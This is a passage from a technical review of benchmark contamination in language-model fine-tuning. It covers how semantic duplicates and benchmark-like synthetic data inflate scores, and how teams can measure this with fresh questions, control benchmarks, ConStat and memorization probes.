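In those runs, the leaked models trained on nothing but duplicates, and the baseline had no extra training at all. Spiesberger and colleagues also ran a more realistic experiment with a proper clean arm. They trained three base models for ten epochs on 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's SFT data, which contains no duplicates of MuSR. For a second version of the set, they replaced 500 examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 seen mysteries. For a third version, they used four exact copies of each mystery instead. These are the scores after ten epochs, averaged over 20 answers per question:

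| Base model | Half of MuSR | Clean (%) | Semantic duplicates (%) | Exact duplicates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 9.9 to 11.4 points. All three gains were statistically significant, but the test compared results across questions and did not account for variation between training seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation between seeds as high as 4.4 points for their Greek model. With that much variation here, the average gain of 10.9 points would have a standard error of 4.4 × √(2/3), or 3.6 points, so seed variation is unlikely to explain the overall result.

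The result for Olmo 3 is the least reliable. After five epochs, the model trained on semantic duplicates scored no higher than the clean one on unseen mysteries (56.5% against 57.4%). The clean model then got worse, which accounts for part of the final gap. Using the better of the five-epoch and final checkpoints for each model would have reduced the gain from 11.4 points to 5. The same choice would not change the gains for the two Qwen models.

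Training on exact duplicates raised scores on seen items by 23 to 32 points more than on unseen items. With semantic duplicates, the difference was only 3 to 6 points. Checking for unusually high scores on the duplicated items is therefore a good way to detect exact leakage, but it can miss most of the effect of semantic duplicates.

The clean set may also have lacked the teacher model's reasoning. If the duplicates came with reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, as in the first experiment, some of the gain could come from that reasoning rather than from leakage. Replacing 500 clean examples with the same model's reasoning on unrelated logic problems would test this. The runs with exact copies are partial evidence against a teacher effect, since those copies did not help Olmo 3 on unseen mysteries.

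It is debatable whether the dose was realistic. In the Olmo 3 data, about 40% of the 0.1% of texts most similar to an MBPP problem were duplicates of it, which works out at

0.4 × 0.001 = 4 in 10,000

for each test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR and call it conservative. But at the same rate, duplicates of the 427 MBPP problems would make up 17% of all training examples, unless many examples each duplicated several problems. That seems too high for a general corpus. The rate also comes from simple programming exercises, which are far more common in ordinary text than two-suspect murder mysteries. The experiment shows what happens when 5% of an SFT set duplicates half of one benchmark. This could happen when a team generates data with the benchmark in mind, but it's probably well above the accidental rate for most benchmarks.

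### Data that resemble the test without copying it

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* distinguishes "benchleaking", in which test examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimizes for a benchmark without using its test examples. Benchmaxxing includes generating questions similar to the benchmark's, training the model on the benchmark's answer format, and guessing what a grader will reward. Training on the benchmark-adjacent data described earlier is one form of benchmaxxing.

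The difference between training on a test set and training on synthetic data that resembles it matters for judging a developer's conduct, but it may matter less for interpreting a score. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports controlled experiments with models of different sizes in which such synthetic data can inflate benchmark scores as much as training on the test set.

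The paper measures this with an Inflation Score, which is the amount by which added training data widen the gap between accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on a held-out test of the same capability. Let B be accuracy on the benchmark and H accuracy on the held-out test, with 1 for the model trained on the added data and 0 for the model without them. The score can then be written as

I = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀).

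If the added data raise the benchmark score from 50 to 66 and the held-out score from 48 to 54, the Inflation Score is (66 − 54) − (50 − 48) = 10 points. The other 6 points of the 16-point benchmark gain also appear on the held-out test, so a positive Inflation Score is compatible with some real improvement.

The result depends on the held-out test. For Qwen3.5-9B with semantic duplicates, using the unseen half of MuSR as the held-out test gives (77.6 − 74.7) − (62.3 − 63.3), or 3.9 points. A test on which the clean and leaked models scored the same would instead give 15.3 points, the whole gain on the seen half.

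To test whether the gains transfer, the researchers created Factory-GSM, a rewrite of GSM8K that keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting. In an invented example, a question about the eggs left over after breakfast might become one about the parts left over after an inspection, with the same calculation. Models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts specific to the benchmark. The drop supports this explanation only if it is larger than the drop for a model trained without the added data, because an unfamiliar setting could make the problems harder for any model.

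The researchers also looked for ways to detect this kind of specialization. Gradient similarity, which compares how training examples and test questions would change the model's parameters, detected it better than embedding-based decontamination, though imperfectly, possibly because two arithmetic problems can have different subjects but teach the same steps. Alemohammad and colleagues split their synthetic text by embedding similarity to GSM8K, so the two parts might not have differed in what they taught.

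The paper found similar patterns in an audit of 46 open-weight models, which makes it less likely that the effect occurs only in laboratory conditions. However, the audit is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because models that differ in their data usually differ in other ways, and nobody has trained a matching copy of each model without the suspect data.

### When leakage looks like quality

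A dataset that contains leaked benchmark questions can look very good to a team that sees only average scores. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three datasets. The first had 15,000 clean examples from OpenThoughts3, a public collection of reasoning traces. The second had 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every question in six benchmarks, or 13,735 examples in total. The third was all 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3.

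| Benchmark | 15,000 clean (%) | 13,735 with leaked benchmarks (%) | 1.2 million clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPQA | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Average | 42.47 | 53.27 | 61.18 |

The model trained on the leaked set scored 10.8 points higher than the one trained on the 15,000-example set, despite seeing fewer examples. Increasing the clean data 80-fold, to 1.2 million examples, raised the average by 18.7 points, so leaking about 1,245 questions produced a gain more than half as large. On GPQA and Minerva Math, the model trained on the leaked set outscored the one trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

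A ranking by efficiency, like the one in *OpenDataArena*, would favour the leaked set even more. Measured from the model's average of 27.2% before this training, the gain per thousand examples was 1.90 points for the leaked set, 1.02 for the small clean set and 0.03 for the large one. Someone who did not know about the leak could reasonably describe the 13,735 examples as a small, carefully chosen dataset that teaches reasoning well.

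The leaked model's scores were also not suspiciously high, so an ordinary score is poor evidence that a dataset is clean. The model got 60% of the AIME questions wrong, although it had trained on all of them. One reason may be that some of the solutions it trained on were wrong. Wang and colleagues had QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, write solutions to the benchmark questions. QwQ-32B solved only 57% of the Minerva Math questions within 64 attempts, and when every attempt failed, they used a wrong solution. A long solution is also harder to memorize than a single-letter answer.

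All the test questions were in the leaked set, so the comparison can't show how much of the 10.8-point gain came from exposure and how much from familiarity. Leaving half of the questions out of the leaked set would have helped separate the two, and testing on a seventh benchmark could have shown how much of the gain carried over.

### Why unseen items are not a clean control

A common way to correct for leakage is to score only the test items that have no duplicates. In the running example, this leaves 900 items, on which the synthetic arm leads by 2.8 points. But the experiments on MuSR, TruthfulQA and MMLU show that leaked items can also raise scores on other items in the same benchmark. If the duplicates raised accuracy by 30 points on the 100 affected items and by 3 points on the others, they would account for the entire 2.8-point lead.

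Retraining without the duplicates largely avoids this problem, because the retrained model's score on the full benchmark reflects the loss of both the direct and the indirect benefit. Removing items from the test takes away only the direct benefit.

The indirect effect ranged from zero to almost 60 points in these experiments, so the team can't use a figure from another benchmark. It can measure the effect on its own benchmark by adding duplicates of test items to the public set. Suppose the synthetic set has 300 duplicates of 100 test items. The team picks 100 items at random from those with no duplicate in either set, writes three duplicates of each, and replaces 300 public examples with them. For comparison, it trains another model with the same 300 public examples replaced by examples that cover the same topics but don't duplicate any test items.

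If the added duplicates raise accuracy by 25 points on the 100 duplicated items and by 1 point on the other 900, they raise the overall score by 2.5 + 0.9 = 3.4 points. This would suggest that leakage of the same kind could explain more than half of the six-point lead. Counting only the duplicated items would give 2.5 points.

The estimate is useful only if the added duplicates resemble those in the synthetic set. Their wording should differ from the test items about as much as the synthetic duplicates' wording does, and their answers should come from the same teacher. The number of copies also matters. Chai and colleagues included each leaked question one, three or five times, and more copies generally inflated scores more. The team should also repeat the experiment with different randomly chosen items and training seeds, since a one-point effect on the other 900 items is smaller than the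 usual variation between runs.

### Is it wrong to train on common tasks?

One could object that training data should cover all common tasks or, more strongly, that developers who manage this no longer need models to generalize far beyond their training. Language models may be useful even if most of their generalization is shallow.

Spiesberger and colleagues reply to developers who train on test-like items on purpose that even a model that perfectly handles everything between its training examples may not be equivalent in practice to one that can deal with unfamiliar problems. They also ask these developers to acknowledge that their training and test data are no longer separate. Without that separation, a test score may describe only performance on the tasks the training data covered, not on new questions. However, they warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models,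 since a gain can be partly shallow and still be real.

The MBPP result gives the objection some support, because training on duplicates also improved performance on HumanEval. A company that mostly needs short Python functions would benefit from either kind of gain and would have little reason to reject the synthetic dataset for containing common exercises.

A team choosing between two datasets, however, needs to know whether the training data cover the benchmark better than they cover users' requests. Suppose that the synthetic set contains duplicates of 10% of the test items and 10% of users' requests, and that a duplicate raises accuracy by 30 points in either case. The benchmark then measures this benefit accurately. If the set covers only 1% of users' requests, the direct benefit is 3 points on the benchmark but 0.3 points in use, so the benchmark overstates it by 2.7 points. The team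 can check this by repeating its duplicate search with a sample of real requests in place of the test items.

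## Testing on new or rewritten questions

The team can also leave the training data unchanged, collect new questions that match the benchmark's specification, and test both models on them to see whether the model trained on synthetic data still leads by as much. This doesn't require a list of duplicates, so it can reveal the effect of leaked items that every search missed.

### Comparing the two leads

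Suppose that the team in the running example writes such questions and gets these scores:

| | Old benchmark (%) | New questions (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic arm | 66 | 58 | −8 |
| Public arm | 60 | 57 | −3 |
| Lead | 6 | 1 | −5 |

The remainder is the part of the old lead that is missing on the new questions:

remainder = (synthetic − public on old items) − (synthetic − public on new items) = (66 − 60) − (58 − 57) = 5 points.

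A fall in both arms is not by itself evidence of leakage, because the new questions may be harder. If both arms had fallen by eight points, to 58 and 52, the lead would still be six points and the remainder would be zero. However, equal falls don't rule out leakage, because the base model might have trained on the benchmark. That would raise both arms' old scores but wouldn't explain the lead.

The remainder measures leakage only if nothing else makes the new questions harder for one arm than for the other. For example, if the new questions are longer than the old ones and the public set contains many long passages, the public arm will lose fewer points on the new questions, and the remainder will be positive without any leak. The team can test this assumption by calculating remainders for pairs of other datasets that it believes are clean. If those remainders are often four or five points,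 the old and new questions must differ in some way besides leakage that affects the remainder.

If the arms disagree on 22% of the new questions, as they did on the old ones, the remainder with 1,000 new questions is 5 points, plus or minus about 4.1. With 250 new questions, the margin is about 6.5 points, so the true remainder could be zero. Even with unlimited new questions, the margin would be 2.9 points because the old benchmark has only 1,000 items. These margins leave out variation between training seeds. Some of this variation cancels out because a seed that makes a model better at everything raises its scores on both tests.

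A change in difficulty can also shrink a lead that has nothing to do with leakage. If the synthetic arm scores 66% on the old questions and the public arm scores 60%, the synthetic arm's odds of answering correctly (66 to 34) are about 1.29 times the public arm's (60 to 40). On a new test so easy that the public arm scores 96%, the same ratio of odds would put the synthetic arm at 96.9%. The lead would fall from six points to less than one, a drop of about five points without any leakage. The new questions should therefore produce scores in a similar range to the old ones.

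The remainder can also be too small, because training on leaked items sometimes helps with similar questions. In Chai and colleagues' TruthfulQA experiment, Llama 3 gained almost as much on unseen questions as on leaked ones, so the remainder between the leaked and clean models would have been less than four points.

### Writing the benchmark a second time

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a new version of the GSM8K set of arithmetic word problems. Annotators wrote it without help from language models. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of the 2,108 drafts, 1,419 passed,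 so a rewritten test without this check could contain many faulty or ambiguous questions. After an audit and a final selection to match the numerical size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 problems remained.

The researchers also compared the difficulty of the two sets. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A check with language models that predate GSM8K is less informative because those models are weak, with GPT-2 XL solving less than 1% of either set.

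The largest fall from GSM8K to GSM1k was eight points, for Yi-6B-Chat (43.7% to 35.7%). GPT-4o hardly changed (93.1% to 92.9%), and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on the new problems. The published scores also make it possible to calculate remainders for fine-tuned models and their base models. Xwin-Math is a family of Llama 2 models fine-tuned for mathematics, and these are its gains over Llama 2 in points:

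| Model size | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on GSM1k | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.1 | 37.6 | 3.5 ± 4.7 |
| 13B | 42.4 | 35.0 | 7.4 ± 5.0 |
| 70B | 25.4 | 22.8 | 2.6 ± 5.0 |

More than four fifths of each gain carried over to the new problems, so the models learned far more during fine-tuning than the answers to GSM8K. The part that did not carry over is positive in all three cases, but it is clearly above zero only for the 13B model.

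These estimates depend on the prompt. With a different prompt, the remainder for the 7B model is 1.9 points instead of 3.5. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k with one prompt, but 76.0% and 69.6% with the other. The low scores probably come from answers in the wrong format, in which case they can't be used to tell whether the model benefits from leakage.

A model can also do better on GSM8K than on GSM1k without having trained on any test items. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which is usually higher if the model has trained on that text. The rank correlation between this probability and the fall in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was only 0.36. The Llemma models' scores hardly fell, even though their training data contained a few GSM8K examples. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest falls but assigned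 the questions a relatively low probability. The researchers suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to GSM8K or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores. If the developers of only one of two datasets did either, a comparison could favor that dataset more on GSM8K than on GSM1k.

GSM1k cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem, and is now of little use for testing new models. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, is marked as deprecated from January 2025 and lists five models above 95%. The company had promised to publish the problems by June 2025, and its *gsm1k* repository now contains a public test set. The problems still work as unseen questions if a team's base model and training data all predate the release.

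### Questions dated after training

Contests provide a steady supply of new questions with known dates. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 programming problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. Anyone testing a model can limit the test to problems published after the model's training data ends.

The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek instruction model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on older ones. Its scores on problems from AtCoder, another site, stayed fairly steady, and several other models showed no similar drop on the same LeetCode problems. Leakage of LeetCode problems explains this pattern better than a general rise in difficulty. The DeepSeek base model's score also fell, from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May to about 0% on those from September. Its pretraining data therefore probably contained the older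 problems, and any two models fine-tuned from it would share the leak.

A question is fresh for a comparison of datasets only if it is newer than the base model, both datasets and the teacher. If people wrote the public set in 2023 and a 2026 teacher wrote the synthetic set, questions from a 2025 contest could be fresh for the model trained on the public set but not for the one trained on the synthetic set. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses 33 problems from the February 2026 HMMT mathematics tournament and states that they reduce the risk of leakage for models whose training data predates the competition. But with only 33 problems, if two models' results differed on 22% of them, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about eight percentage points.

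Some researchers treat questions as new long after they were published. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) describes LiveCodeBench as inherently preventing contamination, although the problems it uses date from August 2024 to May 2025. Models trained since then may have seen these problems, for example in the DeepCoder-Preview training set.

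New contests can differ in difficulty from old ones. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on recent mathematics, tried to correct for this with human results when it compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. For example, if the top 10% of human contestants scored at least 50% in 2024 and at least 40% in 2025 (invented figures), a model that scored 40% on the 2025 exam should score about 50% on the 2024 one. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this method predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

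The correction assumes that changes in difficulty from year to year affect people and models by the same amount. If the 2024 AIME suited language models, they would all exceed their predicted scores without any leakage. The result for QwQ-Preview-32B is harder to explain this way, because the other models answered the same questions and exceeded their predictions by much less.

New contest questions may also resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found problems online that were similar to eight of the 30 on the 2025 AIME and to one HMMT problem. They concluded that these problems were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. The overlap could matter more in a comparison of two datasets, because eight problems are more than a quarter of the exam and the web pages with the older versions might be in only one of the datasets.

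MathArena has since retired its competition tests because models had become too good at them and leakage was a concern. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacements, which use results from new research papers. One of them, ArXivMath, normally has a new edition each month, and each edition is retired after three months. A language model writes the questions and a person reviews them, so an edition takes only about $100 in model use and one day of human work. The researchers report that a model's scores are almost always very consistent between editions from before and after its release, which suggests that leakage has had little effect.

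Single editions of ArXivMath are too small for a precise comparison. Between September and October 2026, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 64.2% to 45.7%, while GPT-6.1 Sol fell only from 91.5% to 90.4%. With about 50 questions per edition, Kimi's fall has a standard error of about 10 points, so chance could explain much of it. The October questions may also have been harder in a way that hardly affected GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored near the top of the scale.

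Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that constantly renewing a test takes a lot of work and makes progress over time hard to track. The tracking problem hardly affects a comparison of two arms, because the team can give both the same edition of the test.

### Reconstructing a holdout set

A holdout set is a random part of a dataset that its makers keep back. Few benchmarks have one, so Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, tried to construct one for TruthfulQA after the fact. They wrote new questions modelled on those in its "misconceptions" category and revised them until they passed four tests:

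- Models that predate TruthfulQA score about the same on both sets.
- The new questions' embeddings are about as similar to one another as the old questions' are.
- A small language model trained to tell old questions from new ones does no better than chance.
- People who see two old questions and one new one can't reliably identify the new one.

The resulting set is called Retro-Misconceptions. Some of the 20 models tested scored as much as 16 points lower on it than on the original questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4.

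Passing the tests means only that the researchers found no significant difference in difficulty between the sets. For two of the three older models, the estimated difference had a margin of error of seven or eight points, so the new questions could have been several points harder and still passed. This is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap, but it could account for much of a smaller one. A team with two arms has some protection, because extra difficulty that affects both arms equally cancels out of the remainder.

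The method also can't recreate every benchmark. TruthfulQA consists partly of questions that a particular version of GPT-3 got wrong. That version is no longer available, so Haimes and colleagues reconstructed only questions that had not gone through this filter.

The researchers who built Retro-Misconceptions conclude that developers are gaming evaluations, but the gaps between models' scores on it and on TruthfulQA don't show intent. Developers could have trained on TruthfulQA by accident, since it was freely available online. Parts of Retro-Misconceptions also appeared online in January 2024, so the researchers guarantee accurate results only for models whose training data ended before then. A model fine-tuned on synthetic data from a more recent teacher would not meet this condition.

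### Changing the wording or the numbers

The easiest way to get new questions is to alter old ones. A program can change the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem, and a language model can reword it. Factory-GSM also changes the setting of each problem.

Altered questions can help detect memorized answers, but they stay close to the originals. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing only the numbers covers a tiny part of the possible problems, and Balunovic and colleagues note that altered problems still need the same reasoning. A model that learned the method from a leaked solution can therefore keep its advantage, in which case the gap between its scores on the original and altered questions will underestimate the effect of leakage. Rewording can also change a question's difficulty, which Al-Lawati and colleagues give as a reason not to rely on it.

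Mistakes in rewriting can hide leakage. One GSM8K problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The answer is 624. If a rewrite changes "twice a week" to "every two weeks", the correct answer becomes 156. If the answer key still has 624, a model that has memorized the original answer gets the point and a model that solves the new problem does not. Having someone solve each new problem independently, as was done for GSM1k, would catch this error.

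Faulty questions that both arms get wrong do less harm. If they make up 10% of the new test, a true six-point lead shrinks to 5.4 points, which adds only 0.6 points to the remainder.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) compare models' scores on intact and damaged benchmark questions. In the control condition, one copy of a model passes a question on as completely as possible, and a second copy answers it. In the other conditions, one or more copies each delete, reword and distort parts of the question, and the answering copy sees only the combined results. The researchers argue that damaged questions should not produce higher scores than intact ones unless the fragments trigger recall of the benchmark. Several models scored higher on the damaged questions.

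The gains could also have causes other than memory. Several rewritten versions can give the answering copy different ways of reading the question, and the copies that rewrite it may do some of the reasoning. The study also used only 100 questions, so gains of a few points could be due to chance. Repeating the procedure on new questions would help, because a gain of the same size there could not come from memory of the benchmark.

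### Predicting the old score with ConStat

ConStat is a statistical test that uses other models to correct for differences in difficulty. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by its effect, as a score that is higher than a model's performance on a similar benchmark would predict. The similar benchmark can consist of reworded questions, new questions of the same kind, or an existing test of the same skill. The test has five steps:

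1. Choose a set of reference models. The researchers used 20, plus an imaginary model that guesses at random.
2. Score all of them on the original benchmark and on the similar one.
3. Sort the two lists of scores separately and pair them by rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. Fit a smooth curve H through the pairs, which converts a score on the similar benchmark into an expected score on the original.
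4. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's original score, and subtract the prediction from the actual score to get the excess δ.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn models and questions, to find out whether chance could explain the excess.

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark. The curve predicts 37% on the original, but the model scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. Comparing the two raw scores would give an excess of only 12 points, because that comparison doesn't adjust for the original benchmark being harder.

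In the running example, the difference between the two arms' values of δ is

(66 − 60) − (H(58) − H(57)).

If a six-point lead on the old benchmark shrinks to one point on the new questions, the simple remainder is 5 points. The corrected remainder is also 5 if one point on the new questions corresponds to one point on the old benchmark, but it is 4.5 if one point corresponds to 1.5. On a very easy new test, the curve converting new scores to old ones would be steep, so a lead of less than a point could correspond to six points on the old benchmark. But a steep curve also magnifies chance errors in the new scores.

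To validate the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Phi-2 models on half of a benchmark. They excluded nine faulty training runs, which left 61 models. With new questions written by GPT-4 Turbo, ConStat detected contamination in 98% of them. The best competing method detected it in 71%, even with its threshold tuned on questions known to be clean. ConStat's estimate of the excess score agreed closely with the true gap between the leaked and unleaked halves (r² = 0.94). But all 61 models had trained on test items or rewordings of them, so the experiment does not measure how often ConStat wrongly flags a clean fine-tuned model. The true gap also leaves out any improvement on the unleaked half that came from training on the leaked half.

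In the experiment, the test with reworded questions missed models that had trained on rewordings or for only one epoch. Among the models fine-tuned on GSM8K that it did detect, the estimated excess was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with reworded ones. A synthetic dataset is more likely to contain rewordings than exact copies, so new questions are better for comparing synthetic with public data.

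GSM1k and ConStat can give different estimates of how much the same model's GSM8K score is inflated. Mistral-7B scored 2.7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, whereas ConStat estimated that its GSM8K score was inflated by 8.3 points. The two tests use different new questions, and ConStat measures inflation relative to other models. Those models may also have trained on GSM8K, which would make ConStat's estimate too small.

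Dekoninck and colleagues warn that questions written by a model are probably easier for that model. They could also be easier for models trained on its output. If GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the synthetic training set and the new questions, the synthetic arm might do well on them because the style is familiar, which would make the remainder too small. The team should have the questions written by people or by a model unrelated to the teacher.

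For a two-arm comparison, the most useful reference models would be copies of the same base model fine-tuned on other datasets, because they are likely to respond to a change in wording or format much as the two arms do.

### Separating leaked items from narrow skill

New questions of the same kind can show that a lead does not depend on the old items, but they can't show how far the skill extends. For that, the team needs a control benchmark. As in the experiments with deliberate leakage, the old lead then splits into exposure (the remainder), familiarity (the new lead minus the control lead) and skill that carries over (the control lead). Here are three invented sets of leads for the synthetic arm:

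| Old benchmark | New questions of the same kind | Control benchmark | Likely main source of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Exposure to the old items |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | Narrow skill or familiarity |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | Broader skill |

In the running example, the lead on the new questions is only one point, with a margin of error of about three points, so it is too small to divide between familiarity and broader skill.

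LiveCodeBench also works as a control for HumanEval. Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on its easy problems with their scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more test cases. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both, but many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. For example, DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter instruction model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning data for open models may have lacked variety.

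Those models may have trained on HumanEval items or only practised similar exercises. New questions written to HumanEval's specification would help distinguish the two. Fine-tuning may also have taught them other things. On LiveCodeBench problems published since September 2023, instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 33B scored 8.2 and 7.3 points higher than their base models.

MathArena reports gains on new questions that could still be narrow. Dekoninck and colleagues ran their question-writing programs on older papers to produce almost 6,000 training questions, had a larger Qwen model answer them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on the answers. On questions from April and May 2026, the model gained 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 on BrokenArXiv. BrokenArXiv tests whether models recognize false mathematical claims, and this experiment used a true-or-false format for it. Direct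 leakage is unlikely to explain the gains because the test questions came from newer papers. But similar programs wrote the training and test questions, so the model may have learned what the programs' false claims tend to look like. A control with false claims written by mathematicians would test this.

Across 28 models, ArXivMath scores correlate at 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath, whose questions come from human experts. The correlation suggests that ArXivMath ranks models of very different abilities sensibly, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning a model on ArXivMath-style questions would improve its FrontierMath score.

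A control benchmark with a different answer format can make a general skill look specific to one benchmark. When ConStat used MathQA, a multiple-choice test, to predict scores on GSM8K, Phi-2 scored 36 points higher than predicted. ConStat attributes this to the format, since its MathQA test required an immediate answer and GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning. When it used new GSM8K-style questions as the control, Phi-2 showed no significant excess. If a synthetic set mainly teaches a model to reason in writing, a control that allows no written reasoning won't show the benefit. The team should therefore choose a control that allows the same kind of answer but draws its questions from a different source, and preferably use two such controls.

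## What the base model, the teacher and the judge have already seen

Both arms start from the same base model, but the effect of any benchmark answers it has memorized cancels out of the comparison only if both arms make equal use of them. Suppose the pretraining text contained worked solutions to 200 of the 1,000 questions in the running example, and the base model reproduces the answers mainly when it writes in the style of those solutions. If the synthetic data consist of long worked solutions and the public data of short answers, the synthetic arm might reproduce 100 answers that it could not have worked out, and the public arm 60. The 40 extra answers would account for four of the six points. Neither dataset contains a test question, so searching them would find nothing to remove. Testing both arms on new questions would reveal the problem, because the base model has no memorized answers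 to them.

### Leaked questions that resurface after clean training

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested whether exposure to test questions during pretraining still matters after fine-tuning. They continued pretraining four small base models, two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3, on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For one version of each model, they put five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion tokens, and for the other they left the questions out. They then trained both versions on the benchmarks' separate training questions, using either SFT or reinforcement learning.

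The inflation at each stage is the leaked version's score minus the clean version's:

| Stage | Inflation on the leaked benchmarks | Inflation on other tests of the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| After clean SFT | Above 2 points, except for the smallest model on GSM8K | Almost none |
| After clean reinforcement learning | Above 2 points, and about 4 for the smallest model | Positive but smaller |

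Scores rose sharply while the models trained on the leaked questions, and the advantage then faded over the remaining 23 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on clean data brought the advantage back, so a team that tested the base model just before fine-tuning would have wrongly concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

The individual gaps are small. For two independent scores near 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the 95% margin on the difference is 3.7 points. The published error bars also leave out variation between training seeds. The better evidence is that almost every combination of model and training method showed a gap in the same direction. Kocyigit and Yildirim left out the smaller models' programming results because those results were too noisy.

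They conclude that reinforcement learning turns some of the leaked material into broader skill, while SFT inflates only the leaked benchmarks. For mathematics, this conclusion depends on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K questions. The models trained on leaked data had therefore already seen the original versions of these supposedly unseen questions, so a gain on GSMPlus could come from recalling the originals. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, does not have this problem.

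The experiment changed the base model and kept the fine-tuning data the same, so it doesn't show that one SFT dataset draws out more remembered answers than another. It does show that the amount depends on what training follows. Measuring the difference between two datasets would take four models, with each dataset used on both a leaked and a clean base model. The effect of the base model's exposure on the lead is then

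(synthetic − public on the leaked base) − (synthetic − public on the clean base).

If one dataset led another by 66 to 60 on a base model pretrained on the benchmark, and by 63 to 61 on a version pretrained without it, prior exposure would account for four of the six points in the first lead. Few teams can pretrain two versions of a base model. They can instead repeat the comparison on a model with published training data in which a search finds few duplicates of the benchmark, although two base models can also respond differently to a dataset for other reasons.

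### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

Many comparisons of instruction data use Qwen2.5 as the base model, and there is strong evidence that it had trained on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of the MATH benchmark. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first part of each MATH-500 question and let them continue the text. When given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B invented a different question about divisors.

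The table shows how often each model completed a question word for word from its first 60%:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests are newer than Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when the end of each question was hidden, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The length of the hidden part matters, because the end of a question is often predictable. With 80% of each question visible, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, even though it is unlikely to have seen them before.

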